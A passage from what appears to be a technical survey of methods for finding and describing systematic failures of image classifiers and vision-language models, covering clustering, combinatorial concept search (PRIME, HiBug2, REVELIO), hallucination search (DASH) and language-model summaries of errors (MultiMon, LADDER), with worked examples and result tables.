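The grouping itself compared well with Domino and with FACTS, a 2023 method by Yenamandra and colleagues that exaggerates a model's biases before looking for slices. Csurka and colleagues measured what share of the ten most typical images in a group had the same hidden setting, such as "water" or "rock". When the settings were evenly balanced, plain clustering scored 53.6%, Domino 44.4% and FACTS 58.8%. When the evaluation data had the same imbalance as the training data, the scores were 52.2%, 17.1% and 31.4%. But FACTS still led when it learned its groups from imbalanced data and was tested on balanced data.

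All these methods choose from a list that someone has to supply. For street scenes, Csurka and colleagues wrote 148 sentences by hand, and they concede that such a list may leave out unexpected causes. When they built a list from one dataset's object labels instead, it included sentences such as "showing a bus" but none about darkness or rain. Instead of using a list, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has a generative VLM write a description of each cluster, which removes the limit on vocabulary but adds the risk that the VLM makes something up.

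### Searching five billion images for objects that aren't there

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) applied grouping to VLMs that answer in text. They studied one kind of error, object hallucination, in which a model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. Restricting the answer to yes or no made the errors easy to count and let an object detector act as the verifier.

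Instead of clustering the errors in a fixed test set, DASH goes looking for them. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes likely to mislead a VLM, without mentioning the object itself. One version of the method uses these texts directly as search queries. The other turns them into pictures with an image generator and adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 steps to reduce

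loss = −log P(VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The second term penalizes the generator for simply drawing a leopard. Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 for the starting picture and the detector gives the leopard 0.02. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.63. Drawing an obvious leopard might raise the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95, but the loss would increase to 3.01. A picture that raises "yes" to 0.8 while the detector stays at 0.02 lowers the loss to 0.24.

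DASH uses the generated pictures only to find real images. For each query, it retrieves the 20 most similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. It keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector's confidence is at most 0.1. To check that the error was not a one-off, it then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image and applies the same two filters. Finally, it merges overlapping groups.

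For three VLMs and 380 kinds of object, this produced more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Optimised pictures were better than text queries at finding failures. For PaliGemma, a small Google model, they led to 3,895 clusters, compared with 1,892 from text.

Augustin and colleagues checked ten images per object from the optimised search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them and another 7.8% were ambiguous, which is a fairly low error rate for an automatic process. They also checked PaliGemma's 137 supposed false alarms on POPE, the benchmark that Zhang used, and found that 25.5% of the pictures did contain the object.

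Some of the failures carried over to models that were not used in the search. On average, the images fooled a model built with a CLIP encoder 60% of the time, and the same model with a SigLIP encoder 43% of the time. The rates were 18% for the largest Qwen2-VL and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. Part of the difference comes from how readily a model answers "yes". The SigLIP version also recognised fewer of the objects that were present, 77% against 83% for the CLIP version. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

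The wording of the question also mattered. PaliGemma answered "yes" for about 87% of its images when asked "Can a [object] be seen in the image?", but for only about 31% when asked "Is [object] in the image?", a form included in its training. A description of the failures that describes only the images would leave out this effect.

### Clusters without names

DASH labels each cluster with the object that the VLM wrongly reports, but does not name what the pictures do show. Augustin and colleagues identified that by looking at the pictures. They found that PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, bathtubs in pictures of bath bombs, apples in pictures of colourful Wellington boots and sausages in pictures of baobab trees.

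The original text queries would make poor names. The search that ended in beads began with a description of cracks in a rock, and the beads appeared only during the optimisation.

The researchers also suggested causes. For example, PaliGemma mistakenly identified ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in many pictures of bare mountainsides. The researchers suspect that the model learned this from places with names like Ptarmigan Peak. Several of the pictures showed other mountains. This is consistent with the error having spread to mountains in general, but doesn't prove where it began.

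A VLM could caption all 19,000 clusters, as *Beyond Benchmarks* does for its own. But the clusters contain only images the model got wrong, so, like the list of Tesla crashes, they give no failure rate. To measure how often the model fails on bead pictures, someone would have to collect such pictures without regard to the model's answers and count the failures.

Repair didn't have to wait for the names. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on up to 200 misleading images per object, with "no" as the right answer, together with a larger number of pictures that did contain the object. Accuracy changed as follows:

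| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination clusters kept out of training | 0% | 57.6% |
| DASH-B, a benchmark of people-checked images from the search | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| AMBER, questions about whether an object exists | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| POPE | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| General questions about pictures | 70.4% | 69.5% |

The first row starts at zero because the original model had given the wrong answer on every image in those clusters. An earlier round of training reached 77.7% on them, but it also made the model miss more objects that were present. The final version, trained with different pictures of real objects, recognised 85.1% of the objects that were present, against 81.1% for the original model. The gain on unseen clusters suggests that the model learned more than a list of exceptions, although it still gave the wrong answer on 42% of those images. Its captions also became slightly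 worse.

An engineer who only wants the model to hallucinate fewer leopards may therefore not need a description, but one who has to warn users or decide whether beads matter for a particular product still needs one.

### Whether nearby images mean the same thing

All of these methods use distance or direction in an embedding space as a stand-in for meaning. Rezaei and colleagues tested the use of distance on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They measured how often two images that shared several attributes were farther apart in CLIP's embedding space than two random images.

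| Attributes in common | Average distance | Farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |

Every figure in the last column would be 50% if distance were unrelated to these attributes, and the lower figures would be near zero if it tracked them closely. The 34% rate for five shared attributes means distance carries some information about them, but not much. For bird photographs with 312 possible attributes, the rate was still 30% for pairs sharing at least 15, and fell to 12% for pairs sharing at least 24.

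They also looked at whole neighbourhoods, which is closer to what clustering does. Among the 50 nearest neighbours of a random face, at least 80% of the images shared an average of only 2.9 attributes. By selecting on attributes instead, they could find groups of similar size that shared about 7.6 attributes with the starting face. This comparison somewhat favours selecting on attributes, because it uses the best combination for each face. Even so, a method that names a group from its average embedding has far fewer shared attributes to work with than it could have had.

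As a result, the names can be inaccurate. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on a classifier of 17 kinds of animal, its descriptions of hard-to-classify fox images included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". It described one group of salamander images as "a photo of the bullet wound". Some of the groups had no visible theme, so a better list of phrases would not have produced accurate names for them.

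Yet images can be far apart and still share a direction. Imagine that embeddings had two entries, one for the kind of road and one for fog:

- a clear village street at (0, 0)
- a foggy village street at (0, 1)
- a clear motorway at (10, 0)
- a foggy motorway at (10, 1)

The foggy village is 1 unit from the clear village and 10 units from the foggy motorway. Clustering by distance would separate villages from motorways and mix fog with clear weather in both groups. But a horizontal line at 0.5 separates fog from clear weather perfectly, and a support vector machine like the one Jain and colleagues used would find it.

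Clustering could find it too if the program first subtracted the average for each kind of road. Both foggy images would then lie at (0, 0.5) and both clear ones at (0, −0.5). *Beyond Benchmarks* subtracts the average for each class, to shift attention from the main object to its surroundings. Domino makes a similar subtraction, but only after it has formed the groups, when it chooses the words to describe them. Real embeddings are far less tidy than this example, so the subtraction should reduce the problem but not remove it.

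A better embedding might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured what share of the ten most typical images in a group belonged to the planted slice. On photographs with simulated errors, CLIP scored 57%, 9 percentage points more than BiT, a model trained on images alone. With the errors of real classifiers, the two did not differ. Specialised training seems to help in medicine. On X-rays with simulated errors, an embedding trained on medical images and their reports scored 76.5%, against 69.5% for BiT.

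On photographs, using the target model's own internal activity, where its errors arise, did nearly 15 points worse than using either CLIP or BiT. The exception was when the classifier relied on an irrelevant cue, where the gap was much smaller. A model that has learned to rely on such a cue probably represents it clearly, whereas a model that has seen too few foggy barriers may have no clear representation of them.

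Konforti and colleagues study classifiers that predict concepts, so clustering by the predicted concepts gives groups that have names from the start.

### When to group first

Grouping first is most useful when there are many labelled errors and no good list of suspected causes. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may have records of thousands of past mistakes but not know what they have in common. A radiologist can investigate a group of blurry images even if the program describes the group poorly. Domino, the failure directions and the contrast method need only the target model's outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose internals are secret.

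Clustering would work less well for the driving company. Splitting its 80 errors into 15 clusters would leave about five images in each, too few for a reliable average, and CLIP might well sort them by type of street. Since the company already suspects weather and obstacles, it would do better to label the 1,000 images for both and count the errors for each combination. If it had 8,000 errors and no suspicions, clustering would be the better start.

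These methods are harder to apply to VLMs that write free text. Domino's mixture model needs a fixed set of labels and predictions, and finding a direction requires a clear split between right and wrong answers. Augustin and colleagues got both by asking yes-or-no questions. Longer answers must each be marked right or wrong by someone before grouping, and mistakes in the marking will form clusters of their own. When Augustin and colleagues checked DASH, for example, most of the pictures that did contain the object came from a few kinds of object on which the detector was unreliable.

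A grouping method can find only the failures that appear in its images, and *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of image generators, criticises all such methods for this dependence on the dataset. Searching billions of images eases the limit considerably. When Augustin and colleagues looked up the closest matches to some of their misleading pictures in two standard datasets, one with 1.7 million images, none of the matches fooled PaliGemma. *FailureAtlas* also objects that existing images make it hard to isolate the exact factor behind a failure, and a larger collection doesn't necessarily help with that. If foggy streets nearly always have grey skies, a cluster of failures in fog can be described equally well as failures under grey skies.

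## Choosing the concepts first and searching for combinations that fail

Some methods start from a vocabulary people understand and search it for combinations of concepts on which the target model does badly. For example, a driving company could separate fog from grey skies by first labelling every image for both, then counting the errors for each combination. Each result is already a list of words, so nobody has to name it afterwards, but the search cannot find anything the vocabulary leaves out.

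### Trying every combination of tags

PRIME, which Rezaei and colleagues built for image classifiers, is the simplest of these methods. A tagging model called RAM (Recognize Anything Model) lists what it finds in each image, such as "grass" or "snow". For each class, PRIME drops the rare tags, which leaves about 100. It then takes every set of up to four tags, gathers the images that carry all of them, and checks the size of the group, the drop in accuracy and whether each tag is needed. With 100 tags, the number of sets for one class is

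100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,975

Most of these combinations match too few images to matter, so the program can skip them. On Living17, a collection of 88,400 images of 17 kinds of animal, the search took less than five minutes to find 132 failure modes, including the black apes hanging from branches and foxes in dry grass. The classifier recognised only 48% of foxes in dry grass, compared with 82% of foxes overall. For about 86% of the failure modes, accuracy dropped by at least 25 points on images that the search had not used.

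The results depend on the tagger. Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 butterfly pictures, where 87% of its tags were right and it found 82% of the tags that applied. These errors add up in longer descriptions. If RAM misses each tag independently, a search for four tags will find only 0.82⁴, or 45%, of the images to which all four apply. Rezaei and colleagues also expect PRIME to work less well in fields such as medicine until someone trains a specialised tagger.

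Two descriptions can match the same images even when every tag in each is necessary. PRIME's list for cats includes both "tiger + walk" and "bengal tiger + walk", each with an accuracy of 28.57%. These are almost certainly the same images, and the tags suggest that either RAM mistagged some of them or the label "cat" is wrong for some of them.

### Larger vocabularies

*HiBug2* searches in the same order but uses a version of GPT to write the vocabulary. The language model compares pairs of images from the dataset, lists how they differ, and suggests properties likely to cause errors in the target model. These properties may describe the main object, the background, or the whole image (its sharpness, for example). Each image then gets one value for every property.

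*HiBug2* drops every set of properties with fewer than ten matching images, along with every larger set built from it, because adding a property can never increase the number of matches. If only eight images show a barrier at night, no more than eight can show a barrier at night in fog, so the program need not check that combination. For sets of four properties, this was about 510 times faster than checking each one. The search can't rule out larger sets by accuracy in the same way, because accuracy can rise or fall with each added property.

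*HiBug2*'s targets included two early VLMs, CLIP and BLIP, which had to tell five kinds of bear apart. It found 499 sets of three properties on which CLIP's accuracy was at least 20 points below its average, and 384 for BLIP, which is far too many to act on one by one. The program removes a set if the model does better on it than on a broader version, but a useless property can stay if it makes accuracy slightly worse by chance. For example, if the driving assistant failed on 60% of barriers in fog and 61% of barriers in fog under a grey sky, *HiBug2* could keep both sets. PRIME would reject the second, because dropping "grey sky" changes the failure rate by only one point.

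### Drawing the missing images

Labels cannot separate the effects of fog and grey skies if every foggy image in the dataset also has a grey sky. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, avoided this problem by using an image generator to create the combinations they wanted to test. Experts list the dimensions that matter and the possible values of each, and the program turns each chosen combination into a prompt. It then ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the right answer, so that a few badly generated images have little effect on the ranking. The method found combinations for which different classifiers often mistook a minivan for a snowplough, a pickup or a police van.

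Five dimensions with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Metzen and colleagues reduce such numbers with combinatorial testing, which can require, for example, only that every pair of values from different dimensions appear together at least once. For these five dimensions, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough. They cover the whole range fairly evenly, so finding no failures is informative. However, the tests may still miss a failure that needs three particular values.

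A program that covers combinations evenly also does not follow up on what it finds. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), a reinforcement-learning program instead learns which combinations to test. It first tries widely different ones, and can then change them in small steps to approach regions where failures are common. *Task Me Anything* (2024) varies the questions as well as the pictures. It builds tests from a taxonomy that can produce more than 750 million tasks, and estimates a model's weaknesses with a limited amount of computation.

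### How REVELIO builds a scene

REVELIO, the system by Chaudhary and colleagues that found the failure on distant barriers in fog, combines made-to-order scenes with a search that learns from its results. It represents a picture as a scene graph, a diagram with points for the things in the picture and arrows for the relations between them. A concept is a small piece of this graph, such as a cyclist in front of the car. A modifier changes a detail, such as the weather or how far away the cyclist is.

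The researchers wrote 30 concepts and modifiers for driving and 33 for household robots, along with rules to exclude impossible combinations. An object can't be both near and far, a modifier can't stand alone, and a child can reach for chemicals only if the cabinet is open.

For driving scenes, the CARLA simulator renders each combination several times and varies the rest of the scene at random. "Near" means 2 to 4 metres ahead, and "far" means 15 to 25 metres. For kitchen scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generates images from a written description of each concept.

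The program specifies the concepts in each scene, so it can work out the right answer by rule. The driving rules are ranked by priority, so an obstacle in the lane requires an emergency stop even if the traffic light is green. For a kitchen scene, the program finds the safety rule that best fits the concepts and takes both the question and the right answer from it. This verifier uses little compute and is consistent, but a mistake in a rule will affect every scene the rule covers.

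### Spending 1,000 queries

Thirty concepts can form 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion. Chaudhary and colleagues allowed each search 1,000 questions to the target model, enough to test 200 sets at five scenes per set.

Their first method is a beam search. It tests single concepts, keeps the best five, adds each compatible concept to each of them, and again keeps the best five, up to sets of five concepts. To avoid keeping five versions of the same failure, it scores a set C as

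score(C) = f(C) − λ × max J(C, C′)

Here f(C) is the observed failure rate and C′ is any set the program has already kept in the current round. J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts the two sets share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. The setting λ controls how heavily overlap is penalized.

Suppose λ is 0.3, the program tests each set on ten scenes, and it has already kept {barrier, fog, bus stop}. The next candidate, {barrier, fog, cone}, fails on 80% of its scenes. The two sets contain four different concepts in total and share two of them, so the candidate's score is 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Another candidate, {cyclist, wet road, green light}, fails on 70% of its scenes but shares no concepts with the first set, so it scores 0.70 and the program keeps it.

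Beam search assumes that the worst combinations contain smaller ones that already cause many errors. If a model handles barriers well and fog well, the program may drop both before it tries them together. It may also drop a concept the model handles badly, by chance. The invented assistant fails on 27% of barrier scenes, but a test on five of them would show no errors about one time in five.

The second method spends half its budget on beam search and uses the results to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the failure rate of every untested set and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program then applies Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible failure rate for each set at random, tests the set with the highest draw, updates the model and repeats. For example, one set might have a predicted rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another 45% with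 a standard deviation of 20. The first will usually get the higher draw, but the second will get it nearly a quarter of the time, so the program also tests sets whose failure rates are uncertain.

Chaudhary and colleagues say this model has to capture complicated effects, but the version they chose amounts to a weighted sum in which each concept raises or lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount. For the invented assistant, adding the separate effects of barriers and fog gives a failure rate of 14%, but the real rate for barriers in fog is 60%. Testing the combination can change the model's weights, but the model still can't represent the combined effect. Yet in driving scenes, 10.5% of the sets tested with this simpler version were failure modes, compared with 5.5% for a more flexible version that can represent combined effects. The two versions tied in kitchen scenes. One likely reason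 the simpler version did well is that a few concepts that are difficult by themselves account for many of the failures.

### What the searches found

The table shows the share of tested sets with a failure rate of at least 60%. "Random" means the program picked the sets by chance, and "GP" stands for the Gaussian-process method.

| Target model | Driving: random | Driving: beam | Driving: GP | Kitchen: random | Kitchen: beam | Kitchen: GP |
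|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 3.5% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
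| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

In driving, both searches beat random choice for every model, and the Gaussian process always found the most failures. It helped most where failures were rare. For Gemini with high thinking, it found six times as many failures as random choice, but for Haiku only 1.6 times as many. Kitchens were harder to search. Beam search did best for six of the eight configurations, and the Gaussian process did worse than random choice for two, by one set in 200.

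None of these percentages measures how often a model would fail on the road. A better search raises the percentage even though the target model stays the same.

The figures also depend on how many scenes are used for each set. When Chaudhary and colleagues used ten scenes instead of five for Gemini with medium thinking, the share in driving fell from 6.5% to 2.0% for beam search and from 10.5% to 4.5% for the Gaussian process. With ten scenes, fewer sets pass by luck, but the budget also covers only 100 sets, so the search doesn't get as far. In kitchens, the share for beam search fell to zero. The paper gives two different figures for the five-scene kitchen search, 13.2% and 24.7%, so the kitchen results are best read as rough.

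Some failures carried over to other models. The researchers took the ten worst sets that the Gaussian process had found for Gemini with medium thinking, and tried each on 20 scenes with four other models:

| Model | Driving: random sets | Driving: Gemini's worst | Kitchen: random sets | Kitchen: Gemini's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
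| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7% | 84.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 88.0% | 2.2% | 28.0% |

These figures are failure rates, not shares of sets. A distant traffic cone on a wet road made every model fail at least half the time. The sets from beam search transferred almost as well in driving but poorly in kitchens. On the kitchen sets, GLM made no errors and Haiku made fewer errors than on random sets.

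A company with several models to test could therefore start with the failures found in one model. But even if the other models fail on the same scenes, that doesn't prove they share a weakness. If one of the rules for the right answer is debatable, every model whose answers conflict with it will seem to fail on those scenes.

### A genetic search inside the car

Chaudhary and colleagues left out genetic algorithms because they expected these to need too many queries. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) used one in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, typically with about 500 to 600 scenes per run. The models they tested answer questions about the driver, any child and loose objects in a picture of a car's interior. The vocabulary has 19 features, including the driver's seat belt, the position of a phone, the direction of a child seat and the lighting.

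The program starts with random scenes and scores the target's answers on each. Mistakes about a child or a seat belt count twice as much as mistakes about a cola can. It then makes new scenes by changing single features or by recombining two earlier scenes, and keeps those that produce poor answers or differ from what it has already tried.

When a scene counted as a failure if any answer was wrong, the search reached a failure rate of 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 38.2% for random scenes. The figures were 88.2% and 71.7% for GPT-5-Chat, and 61.7% and 30.0% for the lighter of two BMW prototypes. The search had a larger relative advantage for serious failures. Gemini lost at least a fifth of the available score on 15.2% of the search's scenes, compared with 1.5% of random ones. The small open model MoonDream2 got something wrong in every scene, so the search could not improve on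 random scenes when any wrong answer counted as a failure.

To see whether the rendered scenes were realistic enough, Sorokin and Friedl recreated 53 of them in a real car, with a doll for the baby. The lighter prototype was right on both the rendered and real versions, or wrong on both, for 89% of the features. Such agreement is easier to reach when most answers are right, so it is better evidence about the system as a whole than about its failures.

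The search produces a list of failing scenes, each with all 19 features filled in, but doesn't identify the smallest combination of features that causes a failure. By counting the wrong answers, the researchers found that GPT-5-Chat most often mistook happy drivers for serious ones, and that the other systems they analysed most often got the direction of the child seat wrong. These findings are useful descriptions of what the models misread, but they don't identify the conditions under which the errors occur. REVELIO uses five queries on each combination to estimate those conditions.

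### When two difficult things are easier together

Testing combinations makes it possible to ask whether concepts affect each other. Chaudhary and colleagues first calculated a failure rate F for each concept, averaged over all the sets that contained it. They then worked out what to expect from a pair if each concept caused failures independently:

expected rate = F(A) + F(B) − F(A) × F(B)

For Gemini with medium thinking, F was 27.0% for a nearby obstruction and 17.3% for a traffic cone. The unrounded values give the expected 39.7% for the pair. The actual figure of 5.7% is two errors in 35 scenes.

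The expected rate is too high, however, because each F also includes failures that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a model fails on 20% of all scenes, whatever they contain. For any two concepts, the formula predicts 36%, so the real rate of 20% would wrongly suggest that the concepts cancel each other's effects. A fairer comparison for the cone is with the 27.0% for nearby obstructions in general. The drop to 5.7% is still large, perhaps because a cone makes the obstruction harder to overlook.

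Some pairs failed more often than expected despite this bias. A distant barrier under a cloudy sky had a failure rate of 65%, compared with an expected 49.4%, though this comes from only four sets. In kitchens, an upright glass with a standing toddler had a failure rate of 35.4%, compared with an expected 21.8%, while a tipped glass with a standing toddler never led to an error. But adding a toddler can change which safety question the program uses, and that may explain the difference. The researchers treat the figures for pairs as hints about the direction of an effect.

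### What the vocabulary leaves out

Chaudhary and colleagues say REVELIO's main limitation is that someone has to write the concepts and rules. They argue that writing a few dozen concepts takes much less work than labelling the thousands of examples an ordinary benchmark needs, and that a language model could help. This is a fair answer for a company that will use the same list on many models, and *HiBug2* shows that a language model can produce a usable vocabulary. Leaving the rules for the right answer to a language model is riskier, since a wrong rule leads REVELIO to report failures that don't exist.

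A list of concepts that is easy to produce can still leave out important conditions. REVELIO's driving vocabulary has six kinds of weather, all set at noon or in the morning, so its search can't discover that a model fails at night or in the glare of a low sun, however long it runs. Glare was one of the conditions in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

Scene graphs could express the relations between objects that Zhang and colleagues find missing from lists of tags, but nearly everything in REVELIO's driving list is positioned only relative to the camera car. The modifiers can also be ambiguous. "Far" applies to whichever object the program added last, so "cyclist, cone, far" means a distant cone and "cone, cyclist, far" means a distant cyclist. Someone who sees the words without their order can't tell which is meant.

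In driving, the question is also always the same. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems use simple, fixed prompts. That is reasonable for a car, but less so for an assistant that people address in their own words, because its answers may depend on the wording. In DASH, for example, PaliGemma's false "yes" answers depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question.

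In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what a test misses if it changes only the picture or only the question. For 1,500 questions about images, they applied five kinds of damage to the picture, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 picture-and-text combinations per question. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few misread letters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

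Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of changes on 26 to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly through all 40 single changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combinations caused errors, but those errors were spread over many questions. About 90% of them recurred when the researchers reran the same inputs. *VLTest* (2026) also looks for failures that appear only when the picture and question change together. Filtering the candidate changes beforehand yielded 1.6 to 1.9 times as many of these failures as choosing changes at random.

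Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose what to test first. With 25 queries per question, testing combinations that covered every pair of settings evenly, as in the approach of Metzen and colleagues, exposed 53 to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions. Starting with the strongest damage exposed 65 to 68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures exposed about 80%. Covering pairs evenly is therefore a slow way to find failures when results from similar models are available. But these are small models from 2023 to 2025, and an order learned from old failures might miss new kinds of failure in a stronger model.

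### The same failure with extra words

The five worst driving sets that the Gaussian process found for Gemini with medium thinking were:

- Town02 and distant debris
- Town02, distant debris and an intersection
- Town02, distant debris and a green light
- Town02, distant debris and nearby debris
- Town02, distant debris and clear noon weather

Town02 is a simulator map of a compact town with two-lane roads. The first set appears to be the whole failure, and adding concepts to it has no visible effect. With high thinking, four of the top five sets again contain Town02 and distant debris, now with different weather. The complete list is more varied. At medium thinking, the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) between Gemini's failure modes was 0.73, whereas the first and third sets above are only 0.33 apart.

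REVELIO's penalty for overlap affects only which sets the beam search keeps at each step and doesn't remove repeats from the results. PRIME's rule, which requires each concept to make a clear difference, would remove most of them. But applying it would take more queries, because with five scenes per set, a single answer changes the failure rate by 20 points. That is too coarse to reliably detect the 5- or 10-point differences that PRIME looks for.

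Town02 is also an example of a result that is hard to understand even though people chose the words. It was among the five concepts with the highest failure rates in all six model configurations that Chaudhary and colleagues compared, but a driver would learn nothing from its name. The researchers suspect that the town's visual style makes models more likely to keep driving. To turn that into a useful warning, someone would have to look at the failing scenes and work out whether the buildings, the narrow streets or something else is responsible, just as someone has to examine a cluster of failures to name it.

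## Having a language model read the failures and propose descriptions

Since 2023, researchers have tried to avoid a fixed vocabulary by giving a language model the failures, or text about them, and asking what they have in common. The answer can be any phrase, including one about relations between objects, such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". Because a language model nearly always gives some answer, the hard part is now checking whether the description is true.

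### Summarising a collection of errors

Tong and colleagues used this approach in MultiMon, the system that produced the 14 descriptions of failures in CLIP's text encoder. MultiMon collects errors without labels or pictures. It compares every pair of sentences in a collection and keeps the pairs that CLIP rates as similar but that a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, gives a similarity of at most 0.7. Tong and colleagues found 2.1 million such pairs among about 617,000 picture captions and put only the 150 that CLIP rated most similar into the language model's prompt.

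The language model was prompted to find failures that matter visually and to stick to the examples. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. The table shows how often CLIP also confused new pairs that GPT-4 wrote from each of its descriptions.

| Pattern | What the encoder is said to confuse | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether or not something happens | 100% |
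| Quantifiers | "Few", "some" and "many" | 98.7% |
| Time | Past, present and future | 96.2% |
| Roles | Who does what to whom | 91.5% |
| Presence | Whether an object is there | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | How things are arranged | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | Slightly different meanings | 86.6% |
| Numbers | How many people or objects there are | 72.0% |
| Near-synonyms | Words with similar meanings | 65.9% |
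| Intensity | How forceful an action is | 62.5% |
| Identity | Man or woman, adult or child | 62.2% |
| Action states | Different actions or states | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Colour, size and similar properties | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | Different meanings of one word | 1.2% |

By these figures, 11 descriptions succeeded at least half the time, one fewer than the paper's summary gives.

A high success rate doesn't guarantee a useful description. "Subtle differences" scored 86.6%, but two sentences that differ only subtly are likely to have similar embeddings in any encoder, and the phrase doesn't identify what CLIP misses. The rate can also depend heavily on which model writes the new pairs. When Claude wrote pairs from GPT-4's description of homonyms, 51.1% succeeded instead of 1.2%. When GPT-3.5 wrote pairs from the description of quantifiers, none succeeded.

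Many image generators of the time used CLIP to encode their prompts, so Tong and colleagues tested whether CLIP's failures led to wrong pictures. They ran 100 of MultiMon's pairs through four generators and judged the results without knowing where each pair came from. For 80% of the pairs, at least one picture was wrong. For comparison, they gave the language model random pairs of captions instead of CLIP's errors and otherwise followed the same steps. The model still returned a list of supposed failures, and the pairs written from that list looked plausible, but only 20.5% led to a wrong picture.

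The system can also search for failures that matter to a single application. When Tong and colleagues kept only pairs whose difference mattered for self-driving, GPT-4 found five patterns, four of them with success rates above 95%. One pattern was that CLIP barely distinguishes "The car is turning left" from "The car will turn left".

Without seeing any errors, GPT-4 named two of the patterns, subtle differences and homonyms, which had success rates of 53.7% and 4.9%. The rate for homonyms was no higher when GPT-4 had seen the errors, so it may have been guessing both times. Researchers had already documented some of the other patterns, such as trouble with word order, but GPT-4 apparently needed to see the errors to list them. A different prompt might have produced more patterns.

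### Contrasting errors with successes

Like the name of a cluster, a summary of the errors may fit the successes just as well. From captions of the invented driving assistant's 80 errors, a language model might produce "streets with parked cars". Suppose parked cars appear in 90% of the errors and in 90% of the 920 images the assistant got right. For fog and barriers, the original counts give the other figures:

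| What the image contains | Share of the 80 errors | Share of the 920 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 90% | 90% |
| Barrier | 50% | 12% |
| Fog | 52.5% | 17% |
| Barrier and fog | 37.5% | 2% |

A language model that reads captions from both the errors and the correct answers can ignore the parked cars, but it might still list barriers and fog as separate problems. The combination is 17 times as common among the errors as among the correct answers, compared with three or four times for each concept alone. Noticing this requires counting the images that contain both.

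A language model can read only a sample of a large collection. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) therefore uses a proposer and a ranker. The proposer, GPT-4, reads captions from small samples of two image sets and suggests differences between the sets. The ranker, CLIP, then scores each suggestion on every image. *RadDiff* (2026) uses the same design for medical scans. It draws 20 images from each set and warns that the proposals may not be typical of the whole set.

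*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) also reports that the proposals vary a lot from sample to sample. In one of its tests, the right difference ranked first 64% of the time with both stages and 49% with only one. In two other tests, the second stage added 9 and 3 points.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) applied the contrast to the errors of image classifiers. For each class, it takes the average embedding of the images the classifier got right and subtracts the average embedding of those it got wrong. The embeddings come from the classifier's own internal activity, which a simple learned formula translates into the space of CLIP or a medical equivalent. LADDER then looks for captions or sentences from medical reports whose embeddings point in the direction of the difference.

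Suppose embeddings have one entry for water and one for trees. Correctly labelled waterbirds average (0.8, 0.1) and mislabelled ones (0.2, 0.6), so the difference is (0.6, −0.5). The caption "a duck on the ocean", at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.49, and "a duck in a forest", at (0.1, 0.9), scores −0.39. The program would pass only the first caption to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o receives the 100 or 200 best sentences but no images. It lists attributes the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences about each. The program averages the embeddings of the five sentences and selects the images that match the average poorly, which should lack the attribute. If their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%, the hypothesis counts as describing a failure.

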